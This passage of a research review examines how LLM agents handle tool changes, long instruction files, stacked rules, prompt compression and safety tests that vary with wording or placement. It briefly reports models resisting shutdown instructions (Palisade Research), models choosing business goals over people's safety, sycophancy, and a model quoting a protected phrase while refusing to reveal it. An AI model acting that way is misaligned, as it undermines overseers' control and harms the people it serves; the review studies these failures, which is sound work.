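The improvement after errors came mostly from giving up less often. The model trained on clean tasks gave up without another call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for the one trained on disturbed tasks. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying with the correct call, which is sensible for a search that timed out. But a refund payment that timed out may already have gone through, and an agent that has learned to retry could pay the customer twice. The tests also cover only single-turn tasks, so they don't show how a bad retry affects later steps in a longer procedure.

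### Training on many wordings

The same idea applies to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, examines the gradients produced when a model trains on several phrasings of each example. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which determines how training adjusts every parameter. The usual method averages these gradients. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

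The thesis keeps the ordinary training objective, which is to predict the correct response, and changes how the gradients are combined. For each parameter, the method called Prompt-TIES does the following:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradient values to zero.
2. It adds up what remains across phrasings and takes the sign of the total, γ = sgn(Σ gₗ).
3. It averages only the values that have this sign.

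If three phrasings give a parameter the values +4, +3 and −2, their average is about 1.7. Prompt-TIES drops the −2 and averages the other two values to get 3.5.

Training this way on 48 datasets roughly halved the variation in an example's score between phrasings on 11 new datasets, but only in the two small models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters), where the training adjusted every weight. Two 8-billion-parameter models showed no such advantage. Their training adjusted only small added components, a common way to save memory, and the thesis suggests that gradients for such components don't line up well enough to merge parameter by parameter.

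The effect on ordinary performance varied. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more consistent but lost some accuracy, while the smallest Qwen model did best on both measures. Simply shuffling all the phrasings into the training data gave the highest average accuracy in three of the four models, but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable.

More consistent answers aren't necessarily better ones. The thesis describes six examples on which the ordinary model was especially unstable. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Performance under a dataset's worst phrasing also improved little. With a refund agent, fewer customers' results would depend on how they phrased their request, but there wouldn't necessarily be fewer wrong refunds.

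### Unseen changes

Nobody can train an agent on every future version of a tool, so the value of these methods depends heavily on whether their gains carry over to unfamiliar changes. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seven kinds of change and then tested it on others. The table gives the difference in success, in percentage points, compared with the untrained model.

| Test | Change in success |
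|---|---|
| Changes from training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New class-level structures | +1.2 |
| New kinds of splitting and merging | −2.4 |

They conclude that training restores performance on a tool set only if that set appears in the training data, but their ablations include exceptions. Supervised training on the transaction set alone raised success from 37% to 75% on the flat merged set, which was absent from that training run. In one run, reinforcement learning on transactions alone raised success on the discovery set from 7% to 49% when the environment rejected invalid calls, but only to 8% when it executed them. The model may have learned a general habit of checking which calls are allowed. These side effects are not reliably beneficial, since a slightly different version of the same training lowered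 success on another set from 77% to 63%.

Other results also point to partial transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only the observation and action disturbances, and its accuracy with misleading names and descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training without them therefore produced roughly a third of that improvement.

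Lv and colleagues got a larger effect by altering 30% of their supervised examples to include new tool names, unexpected feedback and unrecoverable errors. The loss from reversed dependencies shrank from 28 points to about 10, even though none of the described alterations reversed a dependency. New names and reworded documentation accounted for nearly all of the improvement, perhaps because they forced the model to read the documentation instead of recalling a sequence. But the loss was already about 10 points before fine-tuning.

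The gains shrink further outside the synthetic tasks. When Liu and colleagues tested their best model on the four existing benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 3 points on tool sets from the training mixture and 0.3 points on the others. On BFCL with fully merged tools, the score rose from 0% to 1%.

On this evidence, training on known variations helps with those variations and similar ones, but its effect on less similar ones is hard to predict. A company that plans to merge its tools next year could benefit from training its agent on merged tools now, but it would still have to test the agent again after any unforeseen change.

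### Making order irrelevant by design

A designer could in principle guarantee that an LLM tolerates reordering, instead of only making tolerance more likely. In a transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, attention combines information from other tokens in a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. Order affects the result only through position encodings, which mark where each token stands, and a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it.

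To remove the order of a list of tools, a designer can start the position count afresh for each tool description and stop the descriptions from attending to one another. Text after the list can still attend to all of them. If x is the list and π(x) is any rearrangement of it, the model f then satisfies

f(π(x)) = f(x).

The guarantee covers every possible order, including orders that never appeared in training. However, the model must read all the descriptions separately before it can interpret one in light of another, and a model trained in the usual way may handle the unfamiliar position numbers badly.

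This property suits a set of tools, because a payment tool does the same thing whether it is listed first or ninth. It also suits search results that don't depend on one another. The practical benefit might be small for parameters within a tool, because reordering them lowered no model's score by more than 4 points in the synthetic tests by Liu and colleagues.

But order can matter in a procedure. If a shop writes "check the purchase date" and "pay the refund" as two unnumbered lines, only their order shows that the agent should check first. An order-invariant model would treat that policy and its reverse, in which the agent pays before checking, as the same prompt, so it couldn't give the right answer to both.

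Numbers and pointers can restore the order, as in the jumping refund prompt. A model that ignored the arrangement could not revert to reading down the page, but it would still have to follow each pointer correctly. The agent's record of its own actions must also stay in order, because a manager's approval after a payment is different from approval before it. Invariance therefore makes sense only for the unordered parts of a prompt, and someone has to decide which parts those are.

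## Long instruction files, and rewriting prompts to make them easier to follow

Most of the standing rules that companies give an agent have no natural order. The refund agent might have to reply in under 80 words, quote the order number and never reveal another customer's address, and it should behave the same way whichever rule comes first. Real lists can be much longer, and programmers often keep theirs in a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A coding agent loads this file into its prompt when a session starts and keeps it there throughout (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites evidence that such files are the most common way of configuring coding agents in public projects, and that developers update them often. Moving the important rules should help if agents tend to miss those in the middle of a file, but it would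 help much less if the main problem is that there are too many rules or that some of them conflict.

### One rule in a file of up to 500 lines

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this with a simple rule that every new or changed function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. The study ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a program to check the 16,050 functions they produced. The agents never wrote the comment in sessions without the configuration file, so its presence in other sessions shows that they were responding to the rule.

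McMillan varied four features of the files. The table gives the share of functions that had the comment.

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | absent, present | 64%, 64% |

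None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For length and contradiction, McMillan also found evidence that the effect is absent or tiny. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction.

The evidence on position is weaker. The study measured a difference of 5.9 points between the top and the bottom of the file, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. This doesn't support McMillan's conclusion that the study rules out position effects above about 6 points. A cautious developer still has some reason to put a vital rule at the top.

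It's surprising that the contradiction had no effect, since the second file told the agent to keep such comments out of function bodies. The choice may have been easy because the tracking rule was specific and came with a reason (an internal audit), while the other rule was about tidy style. Other agents can handle conflicting rules badly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents with a 278-word file containing two rules that conflicted on the assigned tasks. The share of hidden tests that OpenAI's Codex CLI passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points.

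A bigger problem is that the agent ignored a trivial rule about a third of the time in every layout. Compliance depended much more on the task than on the layout, ranging from 45% for reorganising a sidebar to 84% for building a button. It also fell during sessions. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%, so an agent that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 63% of the time on its sixteenth. The decline varied widely between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in its component files fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but a login task showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the decline during sessions only after collecting the data, so it still needs testing in a new experiment. If it is confirmed, repeating a rule during the session should help more than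 moving it within the file.

The files in this study were short by current standards, with 2,000 to 3,000 tokens in a 250-line file. The study also measured only a single rule with no conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the rule in about 82% of functions under a simple layout and 81% under a combination meant to be the hardest. But it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so we can't credit its higher compliance to the model alone.

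### Ten rules that can all be obeyed

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the number of instructions. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, gives a model the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as "answer with at least 400 words" or a ban on commas. An algorithm selected rules that don't conflict, and code checked the replies. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. All figures are percentages.

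| Model | Average rule followed, 1 rule | Average rule followed, 10 rules | All 10 rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95 | 92 | 38 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 98 | 78 |

Much of the drop in the last column follows from the same p^N arithmetic as in long workflows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each of ten rules 93% of the time, and 0.93¹⁰ is 0.48, which matches the measured share of perfect replies. If GPT-4o had kept its single-rule accuracy of 94%, it would have followed all ten rules about 54% of the time. The measured share was 21% because its accuracy on each rule also fell. The reasoning models declined less, and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows it going through the rules one by one.

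An LLM judge would have missed most of these failures. With ten rules, GPT-4o as a judge passed 66% of replies, though only 21% followed every rule. Hua and colleagues found that an LLM judge worked better than fixed scoring rules, but their judge had to recognise when two answers meant the same thing, whereas counting words and commas is better done with code.

Rules that look compatible can still clash. In a companion test on programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was its only rule, but 2% of the time when it had five other rules. One of those rules required the text of a standard software licence, whose long sentences may have exceeded the limit.

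### Position and "soft conflicts"

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested whether a rule's position in a list affects how often models follow it. They gave five open models 538 questions with two to ten rules in shuffled order. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed 88% of the rules in lists of two and 66% in lists of ten. But models generally followed rules in the middle at least as often as those at the ends, and they found no consistent link between position and compliance across models.

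Position may still matter for individual models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B did better on later ones. Opposite patterns like these would also produce no consistent link between position and compliance across models. Moving the most important rule to the top may therefore make one model more likely to follow it and that model's replacement less likely to.

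Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", which are pairs of rules that a model finds hard to follow together. For each pair i and j, they measured c_ij, how often a reply broke at least one of the two rules. The score for a list of k rules is the sum over all ordered pairs, divided by k:

c = (1/k) Σ c_ij, for i ≠ j.

The average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten, which the paper takes as a sign that longer lists contain more conflict. But for k rules, the sum has k(k − 1) terms, so the score rises with k − 1 even if no pair gets harder. Divided by k − 1, the average score is between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length.

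Even that level may not indicate conflict between rules. A model that follows each rule 88% of the time, independently, will break at least one of two rules in 1 − 0.88² = 23% of replies. Some pairs surely conflict, but the score can't distinguish conflicts from ordinary mistakes.

### Twenty rules, some of them incompatible

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, use a better measure. They compare how often a model follows both rules with how often it would do so if the rules didn't affect each other:

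interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

A negative value means that the rules interfere. For example, when given only one rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed it, whether the rule was to write exactly five bullet points or to include a section of assumptions. It never followed both rules together, so the interaction is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1.

In their main experiment, they drew up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and added them to a request for advice. Code then checked whether the response followed each rule. The table shows the percentage of rules followed.

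| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-5-mini declined gently at first and then more steeply, so an S-shaped curve fits them best. Gemini declined more evenly. The ranking depends on the task, since GPT-5-mini almost tied with Claude Sonnet on programming problems with 20 rules, at 44%.

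Perfect scores were often impossible because the researchers drew the rules without checking them for contradictions. Fifteen of the 231 pairs of rules contradict each other. Nine of those include the rule that the reply must be valid JSON, a strict data format that doesn't allow headings or bullet points. If a prompt contained all 22 rules, the researchers' list of contradictions implies that a reply could satisfy at most 18, and only by ignoring the JSON rule. A reply in JSON could satisfy at most 12, or 55%.

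This ceiling could explain a good part of Claude Sonnet's result, but it can't explain GPT-5-mini's 20%. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline in general to conflicting pairs of rules, though their appendix gives a different cause for GPT-5-mini. That model had 23 conflicting pairs besides the impossible ones, fewer than Claude Sonnet (26) or Gemini (34), so its decline seems to have come from the accumulation of rules.

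Conflicts also differ a lot between models. The correlation between any two models' interaction values was only 0.23 to 0.28, although the JSON rule caused the most trouble for all three. A developer who finds the conflicts for one model therefore learns only a little about the conflicts for another.

### Rewriting the list once

Anand and Chattaraj then tested a remedy that they call prompt compilation. A single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the list, and the developer reuses the result for every later request. The rewriting model has these instructions:

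1. Group the rules by type, in the order reasoning, content, structure, wording, length, format.
2. Merge rules that overlap.
3. Where two rules conflict, add a note about which one wins.
4. Write the result as a numbered checklist, and end with a reminder to verify every item.

It must not add or remove any rules. Here is how the method might change the refund agent's rules for writing to customers (an invented example):

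```
BEFORE
- Use plain text only, no markdown.
- Keep replies under 80 words.
- Mention the order number.
- Put the refund amount in bold.
- Don't use exclamation marks.
- Be brief.
- Always state the amount refunded.

AFTER
CONTENT
1. State the order number and the amount refunded.
WORDING
2. Don't use exclamation marks.
LENGTH
3. Keep the reply under 80 words.
FORMAT
4. Use plain text only. Bold type for the amount conflicts with
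   this rule; give priority to plain text.
Before you send the reply, check every numbered rule.
```

In the fourth item, the rewriting model made a decision that the shop never made. Here the only effect is that a customer sees less bold type. If the original list had said both "settle every request in one reply" and "get a manager's approval above $200", the model would be deciding how much authority the manager has. Someone at the company should therefore read the compiled version before using it.

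A smaller change, emphasising a rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt, sometimes works too. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models' compliance with formatting rules fell by 2–21% when they also had a demanding task to do. Adding the reminder restored compliance to 90–100%, but it became unreliable when several rules applied at once.

### Who gained, and what the controls found

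With compilation, the share of rules followed rose 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, averaged over lists of 8 to 20 rules. Claude Sonnet's score fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The largest gain was 0.43 standard deviations, below the 0.5 that Anand and Chattaraj had predicted before the experiment.

They also ran two controls to check whether the gain came from a longer prompt or from the new order. One padded the original list with extra text, and the other sorted the rules by category without rewriting them. The table shows the percentage of rules followed with 20 rules in the prompt.

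| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 62.7 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Compiled | 56.0 | 50.3 | 32.2 |
| Padded | 48.6 | 48.2 | 21.2 |
| Sorted by category | 50.1 | 46.3 | 21.4 |

For GPT-5-mini, the controls support the method. Padding and sorting each added about one point, while rewriting added nearly twelve, although the model still broke two thirds of the rules. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, because padding alone produced more than half of its gain at this length.

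The Claude Sonnet results are the most interesting for structural sensitivity, because sorting the same twenty rules by category lowered the score by more than 12 points. Anand and Chattaraj stress that the compiled prompt beat both controls on every model. With Claude Sonnet, however, the original unsorted prompt scored highest, and the compiled prompt beat the controls only because they lowered the score even more.

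The same model hardly responded when McMillan moved a rule from line 2 to line 250. In that experiment, the configuration files surrounded one rule with mostly unrelated material, whereas the stacked rules compete for control of a single reply. Sorting may have lowered the score by moving the JSON rule towards the end, where Claude models may give it more weight. A model that obeys that rule has to break up to nine others, and the score of 50% is close to the 55% ceiling for replies in JSON. But this wouldn't explain why padding lowered the score just as much. Counting how often each version produced valid JSON would show whether the JSON rule was responsible.

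If the explanation is right, the replies with the lower score might be more useful. The measure gives every rule the same weight, but a program that reads the agent's output may need valid JSON far more than it needs a section of assumptions.

A further test ran nine models from three companies once each, with 20 rules. Claude Haiku gained 9 points from compilation and GPT-5.5 gained 4, while Claude Opus lost 2 and Gemini Pro lost 1. Models that followed more of the original rules gained less, with a rank correlation of −0.85. This correlation probably overstates the relationship, because the gain is the new score minus the original score, so a model that happened to do badly on the original list will look both weaker and more improved.

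### Shortening an agent's prompt can break its commands

Some developers rewrite prompts to save money, since an agent's record of past steps can exceed 100,000 tokens. Many compression tools delete the most predictable tokens, measured by self-information:

I(t) = −log P(t | preceding text).

A token that a language model could easily have guessed has a low value, so the tool removes it. This works well for articles, where a reader can fill in the gaps.

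Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, found that compressing prompts by deleting predictable text fails badly for agents. They tested three models on text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The shopping site accepts only commands in a fixed form, such as `search[men's shoes size 10]`. Brackets and command words are predictable, so compression deletes them. Agents then produced commands like `search men's shoes 10`, which the site rejects. With a compression tool called Selective Context, all three models scored zero on shopping, compared with 0.29 to 0.50 without compression.

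Zhang and Sun report average rewards of 0.05 or less in all 17 combinations they tried, but their table shows 0.09 to 0.11 on the science tasks. This hardly changes the conclusion, since uncompressed agents scored 0.17 to 0.30 on those tasks. Damage to the command format can clearly break an agent, as they argue, but so can losing the wrong steps. A control that kept complete steps chosen at random, with every bracket in place, scored just as badly, averaging 0.04.

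The paper's own method, AGORA, keeps or removes whole steps and never edits the text within them. It always keeps the system prompt, the task, the current observation and the last two steps, and a small trained model decides which older steps to keep. On average, agents retained about 92% of the reward they earned without compression, although 30 tasks per combination is too few for precise comparisons.

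AGORA doesn't change the standing rules, so these results don't show whether a company could safely compress them. The results do suggest that any rewriting tool, including a prompt compiler, should copy command formats, tool names and parameters exactly. Anand and Chattaraj tested only single replies. In an agent, a compiler that rewrote `pay_refund(order_id, amount)` as "pay the refund for the order" could hurt performance more than a clearer list helped it.

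### When restructuring is worth trying

The case for compilation is strongest when a small, cheap model has to satisfy eight or more rules in one reply. The rewrite takes a single call, and GPT-5-mini improved far more with it than with either control. It is less clear that compilation beats a competent hand-written prompt. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that they did not test this, and compared compilation only with a raw list of rules and with padded or sorted versions of that list.

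With a strong model, a developer should probably keep the prompt's current layout unless a new one does better in a test on real requests. Removing contradictory instructions is a better use of time, however capable the model, because no layout can make a reply both valid JSON and a set of headed sections.

Correcting the reply is another option. Elder and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each answer five times and used an LLM judge to pick the best version, which raised compliance with ten rules from 66% to 70%. When they used code to pick the best version instead, compliance reached 75%.

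Anand and Chattaraj showed that one kind of rewriting does little for strong models, but they warn against concluding that frontier models need no care with prompts. Their results don't show that strong models are immune to the collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models in the main experiment, still broke about 40% of the rules in a list of twenty.

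## Safety instructions and alignment tests that depend on wording or placement

Most of the rules in those lists concerned format, so breaking one did little harm. A rule such as the refund agent's $200 approval limit matters more, and whether the agent obeys it might depend on how the rule is worded or where it appears in the prompt. Tests of the agent can also depend on wording. A tester who asks the agent whether it would ever skip the approval may get different answers to different phrasings, even if the agent always asks the manager in practice. Evidence that the agent's answers change with phrasing therefore isn't necessarily evidence that its obedience does.

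### Alignment tests in other words

In 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing the claim about measurement. They took seven prompts from three evaluations: MASK (which tests honesty), APE (which tests whether a model attempts persuasion) and their own test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes of tone and framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

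The participants expected more capable models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects. The data supported neither expectation, and the participants called their results noisy and mostly inconsistent across models and evaluations. The sycophancy test did show some signs of an effect. Almost all the models varied more between wordings than between repeats of one wording, and hypothetical framing raised sycophancy, mainly in weaker models.

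The noise is unsurprising for such a small test. For honesty and persuasion, each variation gave eight yes-or-no results per model (two prompts, four runs each). The standard error on eight such results can be as high as 18 percentage points, so a ten-point effect in a single model would have been indistinguishable from noise.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, giving five models 370 harmful requests in five wordings each. Average safety changed little between wordings, as did average accuracy in the twelve-template study. But for 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the reply was safe under the standard wording and unsafe under at least one other. Repeating the standard wording five times never changed the verdict for the two models they checked, so randomness probably doesn't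 explain this. For 6% to 18% of harmless requests, models answered the standard wording but refused at least one other. Like the spread between prompt formats, these percentages can rise but not fall as a tester adds wordings.

Yes-or-no questions about values are especially fragile. A model with a settled view that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on 20 moral dilemmas with ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials. Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports a course of action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability when "no" means support. The bias is

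b = p₊ − p₋,

which is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for one that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning averaged −0.91, so it said no to nearly everything. By also swapping the printed order of the options, Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 and would pass this check. Yet when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it still leaned towards whichever one affirmed the question (+0.42 on the same scale).

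Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in free text and have a second model transcribe it. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings on a numerical scale. The peer-reviewed paper *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's judgement. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of LLMs don't hold up.

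Some rewordings add information to the prompt, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same personal situations in eight versions, with cues such as distress or a request for reassurance. Both of those cues often increased sycophancy. The sensitivity score for a situation is the share of pairs of versions that led to different verdicts (sycophantic or not), so if k of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is k(8 − k)/28. A model that is sycophantic in all eight versions scores 0, so Huang and colleagues report baseline sycophancy separately. One of the versions tells the model to judge independently. A model that is sycophantic in every version except that one scores 7/28 = 0.25, even though it followed the instruction.

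Comparisons between models survive rewording better than single answers do. In *ManagerBench*, by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), models choose between a business goal and people's safety. Simhi and colleagues report that a paraphrasing experiment gave consistent results. The differences between models were large, with the share of harmless choices ranging from 7% for Qwen3-8B to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a test of whether models abandon a position under challenge, likewise reports only moderate agreement between paraphrases but stable broad rankings. (The judge's prompt matters too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing it moved one model's measured rate of harmful replies from 13.3% to 37.5%.)

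### The same rule in two places

Moving a rule between the system prompt and the user's message tests more directly whether a model obeys it, but also changes the rule's authority, because the system prompt normally comes from the operator. The model should follow the rule equally well in both places if nothing in the prompt conflicts with it. If the user asks for something the rule forbids, the model should follow the rule more often when it is in the system prompt.

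In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models a block of up to 160 formatting rules in one place or the other. With all 160 rules, placement mattered at least as much as the rules' formatting for four of the models, though they didn't all do better with the same placement. It made no difference for the fifth. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that an agent solved 46.06% of GAIA's tasks with its guidelines in the system prompt and 41.21% with them in the user prompt. That is 76 and 68 of the 165 tasks, so the gap could easily be chance. The agent made about a third fewer errors with the guidelines in the user prompt, and the paper suggests that it followed them too strictly there and stopped early. If so, putting a safety rule in the user prompt might make an agent follow it more closely but finish fewer tasks.

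Palisade Research reported that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow themselves to be shut down when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message, even though the chain of command would give it more authority in the system prompt.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose. Each model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they were given alone. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. As a control, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message. The table shows how much more often a model followed an instruction when it was in the system prompt than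 in this control.

| Model | Effect of the system prompt, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

The negative figures mean an instruction lost influence when it moved to the place with more authority. An operator who tested a rule on Gemma-4-31B and then switched to Llama-3.1-8B would get nearly the opposite behaviour. These conflicts concern format and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether safety rules behave the same way.

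The model gpt-oss-20b gives extra weight to the system prompt, but it got only about 5% of answers right on RIFT's jumping prompts. Respecting the source of an instruction and keeping track of the current step in a procedure seem to be different abilities, so failure at one is poor evidence of failure at the other.

### Asking a model to be more careful

Operators also try to improve safety by changing what the system prompt tells the model to prioritise. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether such changes help a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only make it refuse more of both. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that emphasised answering, refusing or asking for clarification.

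Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model discriminates better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

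The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c (the threshold for refusing) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′ (the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones). Average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with those that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. If d′ stays at a typical 2.4, switching from answering prompts to refusal prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More specific instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

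A prompt that asks for refusals should produce them, so this result isn't evidence of paraphrase sensitivity, but it does limit what an operator can expect from a sternly worded safety rule. The scoring may understate the benefit of some prompts because it counts offering a safe alternative to an unsafe request as a failure to refuse. The three proprietary frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt configuration, so the strongest evidence comes from the ten open models.

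### Parsing, forgetting and underweighting

A broken rule can have several causes, and each needs its own remedy. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide the process into identifying the relevant instructions, resolving conflicts between them and producing a reply that fits the decision. Misreading a rule and forgetting it both count as failures of identification in their scheme, but the distinction matters for repairs. Here is how the failures might look in the refund agent:

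| Failure | What the agent does | Plausible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Reads the $200 limit as applying to each item, not to the whole refund | Rewrite the rule and test the new wording |
| Forgetting | Doesn't consider the rule after a long conversation | Repeat the rule when a payment comes up |
| Underweighting | Considers the rule, but pays because the customer insists | Train the model on such conflicts, or enforce the limit in code |
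| Execution | Decides to ask the manager, then pays anyway | Check the payment before it goes through |

Kariyappa and Suh put a rule in the system prompt and a conflicting request in the last user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. When a model broke the rule, an LLM evaluator read its written reasoning to find the first stage that had failed. Models generally broke the rule more often when more exchanges separated it from the request. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke formatting rules, the first failure was mostly in resolving the conflict if the two instructions were close together, but increasingly in identifying the rule as the distance grew.

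The pattern was different for safety rules. Gemma-4-31B obeyed them at every distance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B usually identified the safety rule but prioritized the wrong instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were mostly in execution, which a clearer rule wouldn't fix. In some replies, it quoted a protected phrase while refusing to reveal it. These diagnoses assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its reply, which Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge isn't guaranteed.

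In some of these cases, the model may remember the instruction but not apply it unprompted. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked for a French version of its last reply. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the rule from the request to zero when eight did. But when the researchers asked the model whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right, so it could still find and understand the rule.

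On the format rules, a general reminder after the user's message sharply reduced violations. Having the model check and revise its own draft worked better, cutting them by 81% to 99%, though it increased the median response time by 48% on ordinary requests. The reminder sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse on safety rules, so a remedy for one failure should be tested before it is used more widely.

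*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were safer after they had first done ordinary tasks. Adding "Always prioritize user safety" to the system prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate at the start of a session from 5.7% to 14.8%, but with the same line, the rate reached 87.4% later in the session. Forgetting can't explain this result, because the safety rate was higher when the instruction was further back in the context.

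The conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested point more clearly to underweighting. The prompts were short, and the models followed each instruction when it stood alone, so misreading and forgetting are unlikely. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity just before it began to write to predict which instruction it would follow. Their predictions were 97% accurate, compared with 80% when they used only features of the prompt. Adjusting that activity raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the instruction pairs. This suggests that which instruction the model follows is largely determined before it writes, but not that the model represents the system prompt as having more authority. Simhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about underweighting in harmful business decisions, since the models' ratings of harm agreed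 with people's even when the models' choices favoured the business goal.

### What training for priority has achieved

Researchers call the intended order of authority the instruction hierarchy. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) recounts early work in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conflicts between instructions made it respect the hierarchy more often and resist instructions planted in outside text. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a later approach that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for working out how the user's request relates to the system prompt.

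The differences within the Gemma family also suggest that developers can build this priority into their models. Gemma-3-27B, whose prompt format has no separate system role, showed almost no effect of placement, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B showed a clear one. The effect was stronger in larger Gemma 4 models, but Gemma-3-27B's size didn't make up for the missing role. Because this compares only finished models, other changes between the generations could explain the difference.

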